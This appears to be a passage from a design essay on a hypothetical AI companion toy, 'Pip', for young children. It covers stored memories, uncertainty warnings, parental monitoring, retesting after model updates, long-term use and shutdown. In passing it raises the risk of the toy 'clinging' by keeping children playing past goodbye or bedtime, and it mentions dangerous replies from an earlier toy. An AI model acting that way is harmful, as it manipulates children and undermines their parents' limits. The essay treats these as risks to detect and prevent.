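A cold reply doesn't tell the child why the machine can't love her, and she could easily conclude that the fault is hers. Arguably, though, it is useful because it discourages her from getting too fond of a machine. One odd sentence seems unlikely to do lasting harm to a child with affectionate people around her. The risk is probably greater for a child who hears such replies every day, or who has few other people to say "I love you" to.

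Researchers could compare three replies: the guideline reminder, Gibson's version, and "I love you too". They would need to record how the child looks and what she does next, and ask her a few days later whether the toy has feelings. Children who hear "I love you too" might well be the happiest on the day but the most confused afterwards. A parent should be in the room throughout to comfort the child and explain.

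### First weeks: what Pip remembers and how sure it is

In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities*, Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues (2026) put a talking robot called Misty in ten American homes for about a week. Each family had at least one child of about 9 to 12. Much of the robot's information about the family was in a shared spreadsheet, which listed their names, a few fun facts about each person, the family's schedule and questions for the robot to ask. Families could change these entries at any time. They could also cover the camera, and had to hold down a button to talk to the robot.

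The study shows that families can use a memory they can see, but it doesn't show that seeing it protects anyone. Keeping the memory up to date was a chore, and families described typing in schedules as a barrier to long-term use. Pip could write its own notes and let the family correct them, which would take less work, but parents would have to check the notes.

Most five-year-olds can't read a spreadsheet of stored notes, so Pip could show them as pictures in an app or ask aloud, "I remember that you like foxes. Shall I keep that?" Erasing a note should also erase any summary or guess based on it. If Pip has stored a guess that a child is lonely, based on several conversations, deleting one of those conversations should also delete the guess.

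Oh and colleagues suggest limiting what a companion uses its memory for. It could remember the rules of a game, but shouldn't use past conversations to strengthen a personal relationship. Under this rule, Pip may recall that the dragon lives in the wardrobe, but may not mention the child's grandmother to seem closer to the child. Children would lose some interest, since the robot Hero's memory of personal details helped keep them engaged. One of the parents also wanted a slider showing what the model has inferred about its user, so that it "can't suddenly think that they're an adult".

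Pip should also say when it is unsure of a fact. Common Sense Media warns about plausible-sounding errors reaching trusting children, but saying "I'm not sure" helps only if Pip says it about the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose Pip gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and says "I'm not sure" about 25. If it chose those 25 at random, it would flag only about 5 of the 20 errors.

| | Wrong among the 25 "not sure" answers | Wrong among the other 75 | Accuracy of the other 75 |
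|---|---|---|---|
| Useful warnings | 15 | 5 | 93% |
| Random warnings | 5 | 15 | 80% |

With useful warnings, a child who checks the answers with a warning and believes the rest ends up with five false beliefs instead of 20. With random warnings, she checks just as many answers but ends up with 15 false beliefs. The answers without a warning are then no more reliable than Pip's answers overall, but she may trust them more because Pip didn't express doubt.

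Before sale, the company should measure how often Pip is wrong when it gives a warning and when it doesn't. No study seems to have tested such warnings in a companion for young children. Since warnings seem to help younger children less, a five-year-old may need something more concrete than "I'm not sure", such as "Let's ask a grown-up to look it up with us."

### Sending the child to an adult

Oh and colleagues recommend that the AI direct a child to a trusted person when she asks about health or trouble at school or at home, or says she is upset. Pip could say, "That sounds hard. Who could give you a hug?" This would address Goodacre's worry that a child gets comfort from neither the toy nor an adult. But nobody has shown that a young child would find someone because a toy suggested it.

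Pip shouldn't always suggest talking to a parent, because a child may be frightened of that parent. She may also feel brushed off if the toy sends her to someone else whenever she mentions a bad day. Pip might avoid this by giving a short, kind answer before the suggestion, provided it heard her correctly.

The Cambridge team advises keeping AI toys in shared family rooms, which makes it easier for an adult to step in. Some parents in Xu and colleagues' study liked overhearing conversations with the robot. One father called it "an osmotic way of learning" what was happening at school. But an adult has to be nearby, so this doesn't work for parents who hoped the toy would give them half an hour to cook.

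### Who should read the conversations

Every night, Xu and colleagues read the day's conversations to check that the children were safe, and no more than four families had a robot at once. If Pip were in 10,000 homes and each home's daily conversation took five minutes to read, the company would need 833 hours of reading a night, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. It could instead read a random sample and anything its software flags. But even reading every conversation at night would be too late to stop a child from getting dangerous advice earlier that day.

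The company could pass the job to parents, and several whom Oh and colleagues interviewed wanted to do it. One asked for an alert if her child expressed negative or "overwhelmingly positive" feelings. Others wanted regular summaries or the power to approve characters. The study interviewed ten parents, nine of them with graduate degrees, about a product they had to imagine. The researchers had also mentioned parental control when describing the product, which may have prompted these requests.

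Alerts to parents can be mostly false alarms, because serious conversations are rare. Suppose a child talks to Pip 300 times a year and a parent ought to hear about three of those conversations. Software that catches 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would send about 18 alerts, about 15 of them false. A parent might reasonably stop reading them. Oh and colleagues recommend short summaries that explain what happened and what the parent can do.

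When parents read everything a child tells a companion, the child also loses some privacy. One father in Xu and colleagues' study was pleased to learn about a test his daughter had mentioned only to the robot. But a nine-year-old may tell a robot something precisely because it isn't her father. Oh and colleagues advise making monitoring visible to children and discussing it with them where appropriate.

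A sensible compromise would depend on the child's age. Parents of a five-year-old might see whole conversations, while parents of an older child might see only topics and serious warnings. Pip should never promise to keep a secret, whatever the child's age. If a child says "Don't tell Mum," Pip should explain that grown-ups may see what they talk about. Some children will then say less, and adults may miss a sign of trouble, but without that explanation children would confide in Pip in the false belief that their conversations are private.

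The hardest case is a child who says that a parent hurts her. Sending that parent an alert could put her in danger. A trained person outside the family would have to review what she said first, so a stranger would read something very private. A misheard sentence could also lead to a false accusation. Neither the Cambridge recommendations nor the parents' suggestions settle who the reviewer should be.

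### When the memory or the model changes

Suppose Pip's maker replaces its language model after six months. The stored notes stay the same, but the new model may use them differently. The old model used the note "misses her cousin" to choose a story about cousins, and the new one might ask her about him every evening.

Before releasing the update, the company should load several months of invented memories into both versions, run the same conversations through each, and compare the replies. It should keep some of the test conversations secret from its own developers, or they may fix only the failures they know about. PIRG's retest of Kumma is the closest example, but an outside group did it, and only after the first version was already on sale.

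Even if 300 test conversations produce no dangerous reply, the true rate could be as high as about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If 10,000 Pips each had one such conversation a day, that would mean up to 100 dangerous replies daily. Releasing the update to a few hundred volunteer families first would limit the harm, but it would also make their children test subjects, so the parents need to know this and agree to it.

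Full retesting takes time, which is a problem when the update fixes something dangerous. The company could release an urgent fix after a short test and finish the full set of tests within days, or it could switch off the faulty feature until full retesting is done.

A safe update can still upset a child if Pip suddenly sounds like someone else. De Freitas and colleagues mention that users of the companion app Replika described something like grief after the app removed erotic roleplay. Those users were adults with a very different kind of bond, but Pip's maker could still give parents a week's notice of changes to its voice or manner and let them postpone those changes.

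### Long use

Testing a new Pip reveals little about how the toy will behave after a child has owned it for two years. Neither 30-day simulations nor PIRG's hour-long conversations are enough on their own, so testers should hold long conversations with Pip on many days. They should do this once as a five-year-old and again as an eight-year-old, since a reply that is clear to one may confuse or bore the other. The company should also check whether Pip adjusts when a child has a birthday, because a toy still set to age five could keep talking down to her for years.

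The company would have to pay independent researchers to follow some families over time, including families that stop using Pip, to learn whether children sleep worse or see less of their friends. In Xu and colleagues' study, one child told the robot early in the week, "you're my new best friend." A father in another family asked, "What if the robot is there for one year?" and wanted some answers before anyone tried it.

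The usage data that could teach Pip to cling could also help the company check whether it already does. If children start playing for longer after saying goodbye, or if one child's sessions start running past bedtime, someone should review what Pip is saying. In a Common Sense Media poll, 79% of parents were concerned about setting limits for AI toy companions, so parents may welcome help. Pip could tell its last story a few minutes before the stopping time a parent has chosen, so that it doesn't stop in the middle.

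When something goes wrong, a parent should be able to press a button that saves the conversation, the software version and the notes Pip was using, because engineers may be unable to reproduce the fault without them. Serious reports should go to a regulator or a register that all toy makers can see, because several toys may run on the same model. The repairs to Kumma suggest that reports can lead to fixes, but those reports came from professional testers. Parents will miss many problems, so a toy with few reports isn't necessarily safe.

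### The end of service

To avoid an ending as abrupt as Moxie's, Pip's maker could promise six months' notice before a shutdown, but a bankrupt company can't keep that promise unless the money is already set aside. If servers cost $2 a month per toy, six months for 10,000 toys would cost $120,000, or $12 added to the price of each Pip. An independent trustee should hold this money so that the company's creditors can't take it.

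Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should plan how to prepare families for a robot's departure and explain it to the children. When the robot is a commercial product, the company should tell parents first and let them choose when to tell the child. Pip shouldn't announce its own end or say that it is frightened, and the company shouldn't use a child's distress to sell a replacement. The Qrobot trial offers only limited reassurance about planned endings, because those families could get the robot back.

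Before the company deletes its notes from Pip, a stuffed fox, it should give the family a copy. A company that takes over Pip should have to ask again before using a child's old conversations, even if that means a revived Pip doesn't recognise her. Some stories could be stored in the toy so that they still play without the internet. If those fail, a child who wants to keep the fox can do its voice herself.
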